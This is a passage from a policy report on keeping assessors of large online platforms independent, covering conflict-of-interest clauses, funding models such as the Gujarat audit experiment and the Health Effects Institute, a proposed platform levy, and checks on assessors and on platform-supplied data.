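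If only interests above a minimum value must be declared, applicants have to estimate what each one is worth, and they may value a free trip or a year of computing credits low enough to stay under the limit. It is simpler to have them declare everything and let the body decide what matters. This creates more paperwork. Authors told Cochrane, which has no threshold, that its online declaration system was cumbersome, and Cochrane replaced it with a short form in June 2025.

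A threshold for consequences makes more sense. Both US rules exempt mutual funds, and without that exemption almost anyone with a pension could have a conflict. If Meta made up 3% of a fund, someone with $10,000 in it would indirectly own $300 of Meta's shares and have no say in whether the fund sells them.

### Look-back and cooling-off periods

> Clause 4. An interest counts if it existed at any time in the 36 months before the application. A job ends on its last day, and a grant or gift ends when the recipient has spent it. For 24 months after the body publishes the report, no member of the team may accept a job, payment or gift from an interested party.

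The first part of the clause sets a look-back period, the time before an appointment during which a tie counts. Thirty-six months matches Cochrane's rule for authors and the shortest disclosure period among the leading science journals. Some roles may justify a longer period. Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy* (2025), for example, requires its governing board members to declare financial interests from the past ten years.

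The rule has to state whether its time limit runs from the date money is received or the date it is spent, because a laboratory could receive a large gift four years before applying and still be paying staff with it.

The last sentence of the clause sets a cooling-off period after the assessors finish their work, during which they may not take a platform's money. None of the three medical and scientific rules has one. Platform assessors need it because a company can reward a mild report with a job or a contract after publication. The DSA's ban on selling related services lasts 12 months and applies only to audit firms. A two-year ban on all payments makes an informal promise harder to rely on, since the person who made it may have left the company by then. The ban also deters good applicants, particularly academics who would have to turn down grants.

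### Why disclosure alone may fail

The simplest rule would let anyone serve as long as they publish their interests, so that readers can correct for any bias. This works only if readers know how much to correct and if disclosure does not change the advice.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both assumptions with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full results. The researchers randomly assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators a written suggestion.

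Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. The researchers randomly varied how they paid the advisers. Some advisers earned more if their estimator was accurate, and a note under their suggestion disclosed this to the estimator. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if their estimator guessed too high. Half of the sessions with conflicted advisers included a note disclosing the conflict.

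| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess by estimators | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimators' errors | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimators' earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

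Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators became warier and guessed about $2.50 further below the suggestion, but the suggestions had risen by $4, so the extra caution did not fully offset the increase. The estimators' errors grew significantly (p < 0.01), while the fall in their earnings was just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.052).

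Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. Most people undervalued the jars, so an inflated suggestion could accidentally bring a guess closer to the truth. The jars held $18.16 on average, and estimators who knew about the conflict guessed $18.14 on average. They still did worse because their individual guesses were more scattered.

A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers with a disclosed conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers suggested prices $31,351 above their own private estimates when their conflict was undisclosed, and $51,562 above when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice more heavily after disclosure, but again not by enough, and they earned $0.87 per house, compared with $1.37 without disclosure.

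Cain and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three of several later experiments in which disclosure helped. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias if advisers could build a reputation and their audience learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found the same if the audience could punish bad advice. Sah found that disclosure helped where professional norms put clients first, as in medicine.

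Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying too easy to spot. In Koch and Schmidt's version, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so a suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's, the system automatically punished a dishonest adviser whenever the audience chose to impose sanctions. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection applies well to platform research. An assessor can defend picking a four-week study over a two-year one, and nobody can prove that money influenced the choice.

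Reputation may not solve the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is less reassuring when a platform hires its own auditor, because the people who need an accurate audit don't choose who does it.

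None of these experiments involved professional assessors, and Cain warns against concluding that disclosure generally backfires. He expects disclosure to help experienced readers, such as managers in government agencies, who know how far to discount advice. A regulator may therefore use an assessor's declaration well, but a parent reading about the report in the news probably can't. The body should publish declarations but not rely on them to correct bias.

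### When to disclose, recuse or exclude

> Clause 5. An applicant may not serve while working for, selling services to or giving paid evidence for an interested party, holding more than $5,000 of that party's shares, or receiving more than 10% of the applicant's income from that party. An applicant with any other interest that counts may serve but may not lead the team, and must step aside from decisions about the team's questions, measures and conclusions. At least two-thirds of the team must have no interest that counts. The body must publish all declared interests with the report.

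Disclosure is enough for interests that are old or trivial, such as a speaking fee from six years ago. The National Academies require board members to tell their colleagues about recent service on a drug company's advisory board, but still let them take part in the decision.

Recusal means stepping aside from a particular decision because of a conflict. It works well on a board that handles many unrelated matters, since a member can miss one vote and take part in the rest. On a team that studies a single platform, almost every decision affects the same company, so recusal works less well. Clause 5 therefore names the decisions through which design bias is most likely to enter. A person with a conflict can still write code, explain data and check calculations.

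The rules should exclude anyone with a current and substantial stake, because that person could lose money by reporting what they find. Tovey, Macbeth and colleagues (2018) likewise argue in *Cochrane's plans to update its COI policy* that, for medical reviews, declaring a conflict is essential but sometimes not sufficient.

Some bodies will want an exception for people they cannot replace. The National Academies' exception for unavoidable conflicts comes from US law, which the Office of Research Integrity reproduces. Much larger failures can occur alongside such an exception. POGO reported that the Academies had declared unavoidable conflicts for two members of a 14-person committee, while seven others had undisclosed ties to the drug industry. Those nine made up a majority of the committee. A body that allows exceptions should publish who else it approached and still apply the two-thirds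 limit.

### Who checks the declarations

> Clause 6. The body's own staff must check each declaration against a full CV, public records and a list of payments that the platform supplies. Before making an appointment, the body must publish the applicant's name and declaration and allow 14 days for comments. Assessors must report any new interest within 30 days. If an assessor has left out an interest, people who had no part in the appointment must review the assessor's work for bias within 120 days.

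Under the PHS rule, the researcher's own university reviews the declaration. The university knows its staff well, but it also wants the grant, so it has a reason to be lenient. Cochrane assigns this review to research integrity editors and a conflict-of-interest panel, and its policy calls for a full audit every three years.

Public records miss most company funding, but a platform knows whom it has paid. Comparing the platform's list of recipients with an applicant's declaration should therefore reveal many omissions. The platform could leave out a friendly researcher, but it would risk being caught if the researcher declared the money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest sharing databases of conflicts across several journals, and assessment bodies could use something similar.

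The public can also help identify conflicts of interest. US law requires the National Academies to publish short biographies of proposed committee members and let people comment, before the appointments if practicable. A former colleague, for example, may remember a consulting job that isn't in any database.

The 30-day and 120-day limits come from the PHS rule. Many omissions will be honest mistakes, so the review should look for bias in the work before anyone decides on a penalty. Cochrane treats deliberate concealment as scientific misconduct.

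### Beliefs and expertise

> Clause 7. Opinions, training, earlier research and unpaid membership of a campaign group are not conflicts of interest. Applicants must list any that bear on the assessment, and the body must use the lists to appoint people with a range of views. Nobody may grade their own earlier study. An organisation that raises money by campaigning on the subject may not lead the assessment.

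Lisa Bero, senior author on the Cochrane review of drug industry sponsorship, and Quinn Grundy argue that beliefs and expertise should not count as conflicts of interest. Every researcher has beliefs, and nobody can give up their training the way they could sell shares. If a rule counts these as conflicts alongside financial interests, someone with a large consulting contract can reply that everyone has some conflict.

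Others point out that beliefs can distort judgement even when no money is involved. *Cochrane's plans to update its COI policy* argues that readers might be more sceptical of a review if all its authors were specialists who had published widely on the treatment, but that a team with no specialists could miss important clinical implications. Cochrane therefore makes authors declare non-financial interests, such as published opinions and membership of groups with a political position, but does not exclude anyone because of them.

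A dispute over animal research shows how hard it can be to separate expertise from interest. The National Academies proposed a committee to examine whether US government-funded research still needs monkeys and other primates. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* objected that 10 of the 13 members had used animals in research and only three had expertise in the alternatives. The institute campaigns for animals, so it has its own position, but scientists who have built careers on one method may be slow to agree that nobody needs it. Appointing more experts in the alternatives would be a better remedy than banning all 10, which would remove most of the people who know what the experiments involve.

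Bero and Grundy are right that a body shouldn't exclude people for their beliefs, and their critics are right that it should know what those beliefs are. Clause 7 is based on both points. A psychologist who has written that Instagram harms girls could serve alongside one who has written that the evidence is weak, but neither could judge the quality of their own papers.

The rules need a separate sentence for advocacy groups, because these groups have a financial stake in alarming findings, in addition to their beliefs. A group's opinion that platforms harm children should not disqualify its staff. But Clause 1 would not cover small donations from thousands of parents, because parents are not interested parties and no single donor would reach the 10% limit. Macbeth and colleagues recognised a similar problem with charities that have a well-known position on a treatment. They decided they could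 not write specific rules for it and left such cases to editors and the conflict panel.

Under Clause 7, a campaign group could propose questions, submit evidence or have a staff member on the team, but it could not run the assessment. The same would apply to an industry association that raises money by defending platforms.

### Five applicants

The seven clauses make up a moderate rule. A strict rule would exclude anyone with any interest in the past five years, apart from diversified funds. These five invented applicants want to assess whether a platform's ranking system harms teenagers:

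- A professor accepted an $80,000 gift from the platform for a laboratory three years ago, and spent the last of it 20 months ago.
- An expert has earned $60,000 giving evidence for families who are suing the platform. The case is still going on.
- A non-profit gets 40% of its income from the founder of a rival platform, who still owns a large part of the rival.
- A consultancy sells the platform $300,000 of advice a year on content moderation.
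- A former employee left the platform two years ago and still has $40,000 of its shares.

| Applicant | Strict rule | Moderate rule | Expertise lost if excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Excluded | Can join in a limited role | Experience of designing studies with platform data |
| Plaintiffs' expert | Excluded | Excluded until the case ends, then a limited role | Knowledge of the company's internal documents |
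| Non-profit | Excluded | Excluded while the founder supplies more than 10% of its income | Engineers who can start at once |
| Consultancy | Excluded | Excluded until the contract ends, then a limited role | Knowledge of how moderation works in practice |
| Former employee | Excluded | Excluded until the shares are sold, then a limited role | Knowledge of which records exist and what they mean |

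An applicant in a limited role cannot lead the team or help decide its questions, measures and conclusions. This restriction would end for the professor in 16 months, when the gift falls outside the look-back period. If the 36 months were counted from the gift's arrival, the professor could lead the team almost immediately. For the other four, the 36 months would start only when the current tie ended.

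The strict rule is easier to apply and to defend in public, since nobody has to judge whether a tie matters. But it is most likely to exclude the most experienced people. Suppose 40 qualified people apply, and ten of them have worked with non-public platform data. Eight of those ten have had a tie in the past five years, as have six of the other 30. The strict rule leaves 26 applicants, but only two of them have worked with this kind of data. If the body needs two teams, each gets one such person, with nobody to replace them.

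Now suppose four of the eight experienced people with ties have only past ties, so they can serve in limited roles under the moderate rule. Each team of six could then have an experienced leader with no ties and two experienced members in limited roles, the most the two-thirds limit permits.

The best arrangement is to apply the strict rule to team leaders and the people who appoint assessors, and the moderate rule to everyone else. Cochrane similarly bars its editors from having relevant financial conflicts but allows them for up to a third of a review's authors. Excluded applicants can still be useful as witnesses. The team could interview the former employee about what the platform's data fields mean, publish a record of the interview, and check the answers against the data.

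## Paying and appointing the assessor

An applicant can pass every conflict-of-interest check and still acquire a financial stake by signing the contract. Suppose a research group with no ties to any platform wins a three-year contract with one, paying €1 million a year, and hires eight people. The platform may end the contract after any year without giving a reason, so if the first report is critical, the group could lose the remaining €2 million and the new staff could lose their jobs.

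Other terms can have the same effect, such as those requiring the client to approve extra hours, accept each report before paying for it, or decide whether to extend the work. Rules on gifts and consulting don't address this problem, because the money is payment for the assessment itself. A designer therefore has to work out who could punish the assessor for a critical finding and how.

### Five ways to pay

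| Arrangement | Who could punish a critical finding | How |
|---|---|---|
| The platform picks and pays | The platform | Hire another firm next year; refuse extra work |
| The platform pays, but a regulator assigns the assessor | Mainly the platform; also the regulator | The platform disputes invoices or refuses to pay for more hours; the regulator stops assigning work |
| A levy on platforms goes into pooled funding | The body that runs the pool; platforms acting together | The body drops the assessor; platforms fight the levy in court or lobby to shrink it |
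| Public money | Ministers, legislators and agency heads | Cancel a grant; cut a budget |
| Philanthropy | A foundation's trustees or main donor | Decline to renew a grant |

The European Union uses the first arrangement for its yearly audits, and many industries use it too. In a 2011 study, Strobl and Xia compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

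If a regulator assigns the assessor, a platform can no longer choose a lenient one, but it still controls payment of the assessor's fee. The regulator can remove most of that control by setting the fee in advance and making the platform deposit it before work starts.

Pooled funding means that platforms don't pay their auditors directly. Schindler (2021), in *Proposed EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a paper for the campaign group Counter Extremism Project, suggested an industry-wide audit fund while the law was still a draft. Every platform would pay a yearly fee based on its size, and the fund would pay the auditors. Schindler pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, before which investment banks had paid credit rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The EU kept direct payment in the final law. The fund would have been only a partial solution, because platforms would still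 have chosen their own auditors.

Governments and foundations have no product to protect, but they can lose interest or change their priorities. Scott and colleagues want foundations to pay for experiments and training, and governments to pay for technical infrastructure and independent research. They expect the research to cost more than $500,000 over two to four years, which is realistic for a few studies but much too little for regular checks on every large platform.

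### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay and appoint an assessor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. They were working under rules that looked strict. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, each team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

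Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
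- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average fee stayed the same.

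Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare false reporting in the two groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
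| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

(A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of back-checks found levels above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far too many readings just under the limit.

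Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. These firms reported more violations at plants in the new system than in the old one. This is strong evidence that the rules changed how auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the worst polluters. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflated the estimate, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

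The regulator's enforcement practices probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when it was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave the dirtiest plants much more reason to change than the others.

The experiment did not measure how much each part of the new system contributed, because random assignment, flat pay from the pool and back-checks all started together at the same plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that none of them would have done much alone. Without checks, auditors could take the higher pay and do no better work. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors clients unless they were randomly assigned.

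The accuracy bonus started a year later, which gives a rough idea of its effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the researchers did not randomize who could earn the bonus, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have contributed.

### How far factories resemble platforms

In the old Gujarat system, as in the EU's platform audits, the company under inspection chose and paid the inspector. Gujarat limited repeat work more tightly than the EU's ten years, but nearly three in ten readings were still false. Rotation rules are therefore a poor substitute for taking the choice of inspector away from the company.

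The comparison works best for compliance checks and verification, because a second team can repeat them much as it would repeat a chimney reading. But the second team needs the same data, and a platform may have changed its software before the team arrives. The body should make platforms keep a copy of the relevant records and settings until the back-check is over.

Measuring effects is different because no instrument gives the true effect of a ranking system on teenagers' sleep. A back-check can find errors in the calculations but can't settle whether the study addressed the right question. Accuracy bonuses would be a mistake here, because a team that earned more for agreeing with a second team would have a reason to report whatever it expected the second team to find.

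The pool of platform auditors is also much smaller. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for a few hundred plants in the first year of the experiment, whereas three accounting firms carried out 17 of the EU's first 19 platform audits. If one of those three advises a platform and another has just finished its term there, a random draw can only select the third.

The experiment also did not show whether companies would pay a levy or fight it, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. They ran the new system for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. A platform scheme would have to deal with both issues.

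### The Health Effects Institute

A pool can also combine money from sponsors who want different answers. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston that funds research on air pollution, has done this since 1980. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chief executives of vehicle makers came up with the idea because they wanted what an HEI presentation calls "a better way to produce science we can trust". The EPA typically provides half of the core budget and vehicle makers the other half.

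Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) must approve the members of its board, who may not be affiliated with any sponsor. After that, the sponsors' control is limited, according to HEI's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025). The board appoints two committees of scientists without consulting them. The Research Committee holds funding competitions and oversees the studies. The Review Committee, which has different members, then critiques each finished study, and HEI publishes the committee's commentary with the results. People who chose and funded a study may want it to look worthwhile, so it makes sense to have someone else judge it.

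HEI publishes all its results, whether or not they suit the sponsors, and never recommends policies. Outside auditors inspect a study partway through if it involves human subjects or is likely to influence regulation. Sponsors help set priorities through a five-year plan and renew their support on the same cycle, so a sponsor that dislikes one report cannot easily leave until the next renewal.

HEI's best-known test came from a dispute over the Harvard Six Cities Study, which had followed 8,111 American adults for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 its researchers reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a difference of 17%. The EPA relied on both studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the findings, and some demanded the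 data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

Harvard and the Cancer Society asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to whichever team it chose. HEI's sponsors, the EPA and vehicle makers, had opposite interests in the outcome because the EPA had just based a major rule on these studies, and the rule threatened to cost vehicle makers money. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. A separate panel from the Review Committee examined the team's work.

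The team checked a sample of the original records, repeated the calculations and tried other methods. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) put the risk of death in the most polluted city at 1.28 times the risk in the least polluted, against the original 1.26. For the Cancer Society study, the figure was 1.18, against the original 1.17. The link between pollution and death became much weaker in the Six Cities data when the team allowed for the fall in pollution during the study, though it remained statistically significant. In the Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide seemed to explain part of the effect.

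This is a useful precedent for platform data. Outsiders tested a disputed result on confidential records without making them public, and critics could not easily dismiss the team because both sides had paid for it. But the team did not confirm the studies behind a 1997 rule until 2000, which would be too slow for most questions about platforms.

HEI has an interest in presenting itself as independent, and outsiders have questioned the arrangement. Six years after HEI opened, Congress asked its audit office to review the institute's structure, credibility and value for money, which led to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986). HEI has more recently started an energy programme, and HEI Energy's *Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton, as well as the EPA and a private foundation. The Marcellus Shale Coalition, a gas industry group, cites a 2019 HEI review to defend its members'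 public health record. This shows what a company can gain by sponsoring a respected institute, even one it does not control, though it doesn't make the review wrong.

Joint funding also works only while the sponsors disagree. *Burning Down the EPA* (2025), a highly critical report by the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, a group that monitors US environmental agencies, says the EPA has pledged to free industries from environmental rules. If both sides funding HEI preferred reassuring results, a 50–50 split would no longer provide balance. The report also says the administration proposed cutting the EPA's 2026 budget by 54.4%. A cut that large could leave vehicle makers as HEI's main funders.

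A levy on platforms has this weakness from the start, because every company paying it would prefer mild findings. For a platform body, HEI's rules on boards and committees are therefore more useful than HEI's balance of sponsors.

### The DSA supervisory fee

The European Commission already charges very large online platforms and search engines a yearly fee under Article 43 of the DSA to cover the cost of supervising them. The fee depends on how many people in the EU use each service in an average month. The law caps each company's total at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

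The fee funds the Commission's own work rather than the yearly audits, so it shows that a levy is possible but does not make the auditors more independent.

Meta and TikTok both sued over their fees for 2023. They argued, among other things, that the cap exempts loss-making companies, even those with huge numbers of users, and puts too much of the burden on profitable ones (Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*). On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but on narrower grounds. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the annexes to those decisions, and the court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a more formal kind of EU rule (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act*, 2025).

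The court found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay. It kept the decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt its method properly. Tar and Newman (2025) pointed out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the court did not decide whether the Commission could fairly rely on outside companies' estimates of user numbers. Anyone drafting a new levy should put the counting method in the main rules, name the data source, and say what happens if a platform disputes its figure.

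### A levy for 20 platforms

The following invented budget gives a sense of scale. It assumes that the body assesses 20 platforms a year and that each yearly audit needs ten people for five months, about what X's first auditor used, at €15,000 per person per month.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance checks and verification | 20 platforms × €750,000 | €15 million |
| Back-checks | 20% of that work | €3 million |
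| Studies of effects on users | 6 studies × €1.5 million | €9 million |
| Secure computing for platform data | | €4 million |
| The body's own staff | 25 people × €120,000 | €3 million |
| Legal defence of assessors | | €2 million |
| Reserve | | €4 million |
| **Total** | | **€40 million** |

Each platform pays in proportion to its users:

platform's fee = total budget × (platform's monthly users ÷ monthly users of all 20 platforms)

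If the 20 platforms have 2 billion monthly users between them, counting a person once for each platform they use, the levy is 2 cents per user.

| Monthly users of each platform | Number of platforms | Share of the budget, each | Fee, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 2 | 12.5% | €5 million |
| 150 million | 4 | 7.5% | €3 million |
| 90 million | 6 | 4.5% | €1.8 million |
| 45 million | 8 | 2.25% | €900,000 |

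Even the smallest fee covers that platform's own audit, and part of the levy would replace what platforms already pay their auditors. The body should not divide its research money in proportion to the fees, because a video app with 45 million users, most of them teenagers, may need more study than a shopping site with 250 million.

A cap like the DSA's would disrupt this budget. A platform with 45 million users would pay its full €900,000 only if its net income reached €1.8 billion, and many smaller companies earn far less. If one platform with 150 million users made a loss and paid nothing, the other 19 would each have to pay about 8% more. It would be fairer to charge every platform at least the €750,000 that its audit costs, whatever its profits, and apply the cap only to the rest of its fee.

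The table also does not show how much one company might contribute. A company that owned both of the largest platforms would pay a quarter of the budget. After a critical report, it might refuse to pay and challenge the levy in court. The reserve would take three years to grow large enough to cover one missed payment of €10 million. Until then, a government guarantee could cover a missed payment.

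### Whether assigned assessors know enough

A platform can reasonably argue that it knows which auditors understand its systems and that a regulator drawing names from a list does not. A team that has never seen a recommender system could spend most of its contract learning how one works.

Assessors can be assigned at random from a pool limited to qualified candidates. In Gujarat, the researchers drew only from firms that the regulator had already certified, and gave each firm a number of plants that matched its capacity. A body assessing platforms could keep separate lists of assessors for ranking systems, age checks and advertising, and admit only teams that had passed a practical test on sample data. It would remove anyone with a conflict of interest before each draw.

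Pay affects who joins the list. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants usually paid, and more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. The body may have to pay well at first to attract firms other than the large accountancies, especially since joining may mean giving up more profitable consulting for platforms.

Assessors also need time to get to know a platform. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should stay for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. A non-renewable three-year term would work for platforms. With no renewal to seek, the team would have nothing to gain from a mild final report. The body could end the term early only for stated reasons, such as missed deadlines or misconduct.

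Random assignment works less well for effect studies, because the body needs the team with the best design for each question. HEI's method works better for these studies. Outside experts score the proposals, and a committee with no ties to the sponsors picks the winner.

### Whether public money brings political control

A government funder can withdraw a grant partway through a study, as has happened recently in the United States. Jane Clougherty, an environmental health scientist at Drexel University, was studying how extreme heat and air pollution together affect the health of children in New York state. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reported that she lost her EPA grant in May 2025, partway through the project. The administration cancelled many other grants too, saying the research no longer fitted its priorities. Clougherty has tenure and kept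 her job, but that did not save the study.

A levy offers some protection because the money does not have to compete with hospitals and schools in the general budget every year. But politicians still write the law that creates the levy, and in the EU the Commission both collects the fee and decides which platforms to investigate. A government seeking a trade deal with the United States, for example, might not want a damaging report on an American platform published during the negotiations.

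The designer can make interference slower and easier to see. The law could fix the body's budget for five years and have the levy paid directly to the body, so that no minister has to release the money. Board members could serve staggered terms, with no single party or ministry appointing a majority. A research contract could let the body withdraw money for fraud or failure to do the work, but not because priorities had changed. It could also require the body to publish its reasons for withdrawing money.

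Foundations could pay for a few studies that neither platforms nor ministers want. They should commit the whole sum at the start, so that later funding doesn't depend on the first results.

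## Overseeing the assessors

An assessor with no conflicts of interest and a secure contract can still make mistakes, change its analysis halfway through or come under pressure to drop a finding. Someone, usually the body that appointed the assessor, has to watch for this during the work. That body can fail too, so its powers need limits.

### Seven checks on work in progress

| Check | Failure it catches | How the failure would show |
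|---|---|---|
| A board with staggered terms and no platform majority | A company or government takes control of the body | Several members leave at once; the board drops critical projects |
| A public register of interests | An assessor gains a tie to a platform during the work | The platform's list of payments includes someone with no entry in the register |
| Analysis plans filed before anyone sees the data | The team picks whichever measure gives the answer it wants | The main measure in the report differs from the one in the plan, with no explanation |
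| External review | The design is weak, or the conclusions go further than the results | Reviewers cannot trace a claim in the summary to a result in the tables |
| Back-checks by a second team | The first team was careless or made up results | The second team gets different numbers from the same records |
| A complaints route | Someone puts pressure on staff or withholds data, and the board never hears of it | Several people independently describe the same problem |
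| Removal for cause only | The body punishes an assessor for a finding | A dismissal follows a critical draft, and nobody gives a reason |

Staggered terms slow a takeover of the board. If nine members serve nine-year terms and one leaves each year, a government in office for four years fills only four seats. If they served three-year terms, it could fill all nine. Platforms may deserve a seat or two because their staff know the systems, but a ban on platform majorities is not strict enough, because platforms with four of the nine seats would need only one ally to win a vote. With two seats, they would need three.

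The register should cover board members, reviewers and back-check teams as well as assessors. It should keep old entries visible, with dates, so readers can see whether a consulting contract began before or after a favourable report.

An analysis plan is a form of preregistration that fixes the main question, measure, comparison and statistical threshold. The team can test its code on made-up records before filing the plan. If the real data are on a secure system, the access log will show whether anyone opened them before the team filed the plan. Teams should be able to depart from a plan for a good reason, such as a product change during the study, as long as they list each departure. For compliance checks, the body should keep the plan sealed until testing ends, because a platform that knew which accounts the assessor would test could fix only those accounts.

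External reviewers are most useful before the analysis starts, when the team can still lengthen a study or add a comparison group. They should return at the end to check the summary against the results. The Health Effects Institute gives this job to a committee that plays no part in choosing the study.

In a back-check, the second team uses the same records and plan but writes its own code without seeing the first team's results. The body should choose at random which results to repeat, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and decide in advance how large a difference it will investigate. If one team finds that 80% of teenagers leave a time limit on and the other finds 71%, the teams may have defined "teenager" differently, or one may have made an error.

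Complaints should go to someone who does not report to the body's director. Junior analysts, platform employees, rejected applicants and the platform itself should all be able to complain. A year without complaints may mean that nothing went wrong or that people were afraid to speak, so the body should also interview staff who leave.

If the body removes an assessor on one of the grounds in the contract, it should explain the decision in writing and let someone outside the body hear an appeal. Board members need the same protection, since staggered terms give little protection if a minister can dismiss everyone at once.

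### Checking the data a platform supplies

All seven checks can miss a fault in the data, because the reviewers and the second team may work from the same faulty file. This happened to the researchers in Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018 to give academics access to Facebook data.

Its main dataset covered web links that people had shared publicly on Facebook at least 100 times. For each link, it gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions, with details such as users' country, age, gender and political leaning. According to Allen and colleagues' addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (2022), Facebook announced on 10 September 2021 that it had left out US users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users.

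By then, researchers had used the data for two years in many studies of misinformation, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Facebook apologised on a call with about three dozen of them and acknowledged that the error affected an unknown number of papers. The error did not affect data from other countries, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

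Such an omission can greatly distort an average. Suppose 100 million politically engaged users each see ten misleading links a month, and 100 million other users each see two. The true average is six, but a dataset that covers only the first group gives an average of ten. The Facebook dataset had about 10 trillion cells, but even that much data can't make up for leaving out a group of users.

Facebook called the omission a technical error. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found it by comparing the researchers' data with a report on top posts Facebook released in August, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. Another researcher, Cody Buntain, told The New York Times that the group should have demanded more evidence that the data were valid.

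An assessor can make these checks before starting its analysis:

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare totals with figures the platform has published elsewhere | Missing users or posts; this is how Giglietto found the error |
| Obtain the code that extracted the data and a list of every filter | Deliberate and accidental exclusions |
| Count records by country, age, level of activity and date | Missing groups and sudden gaps |
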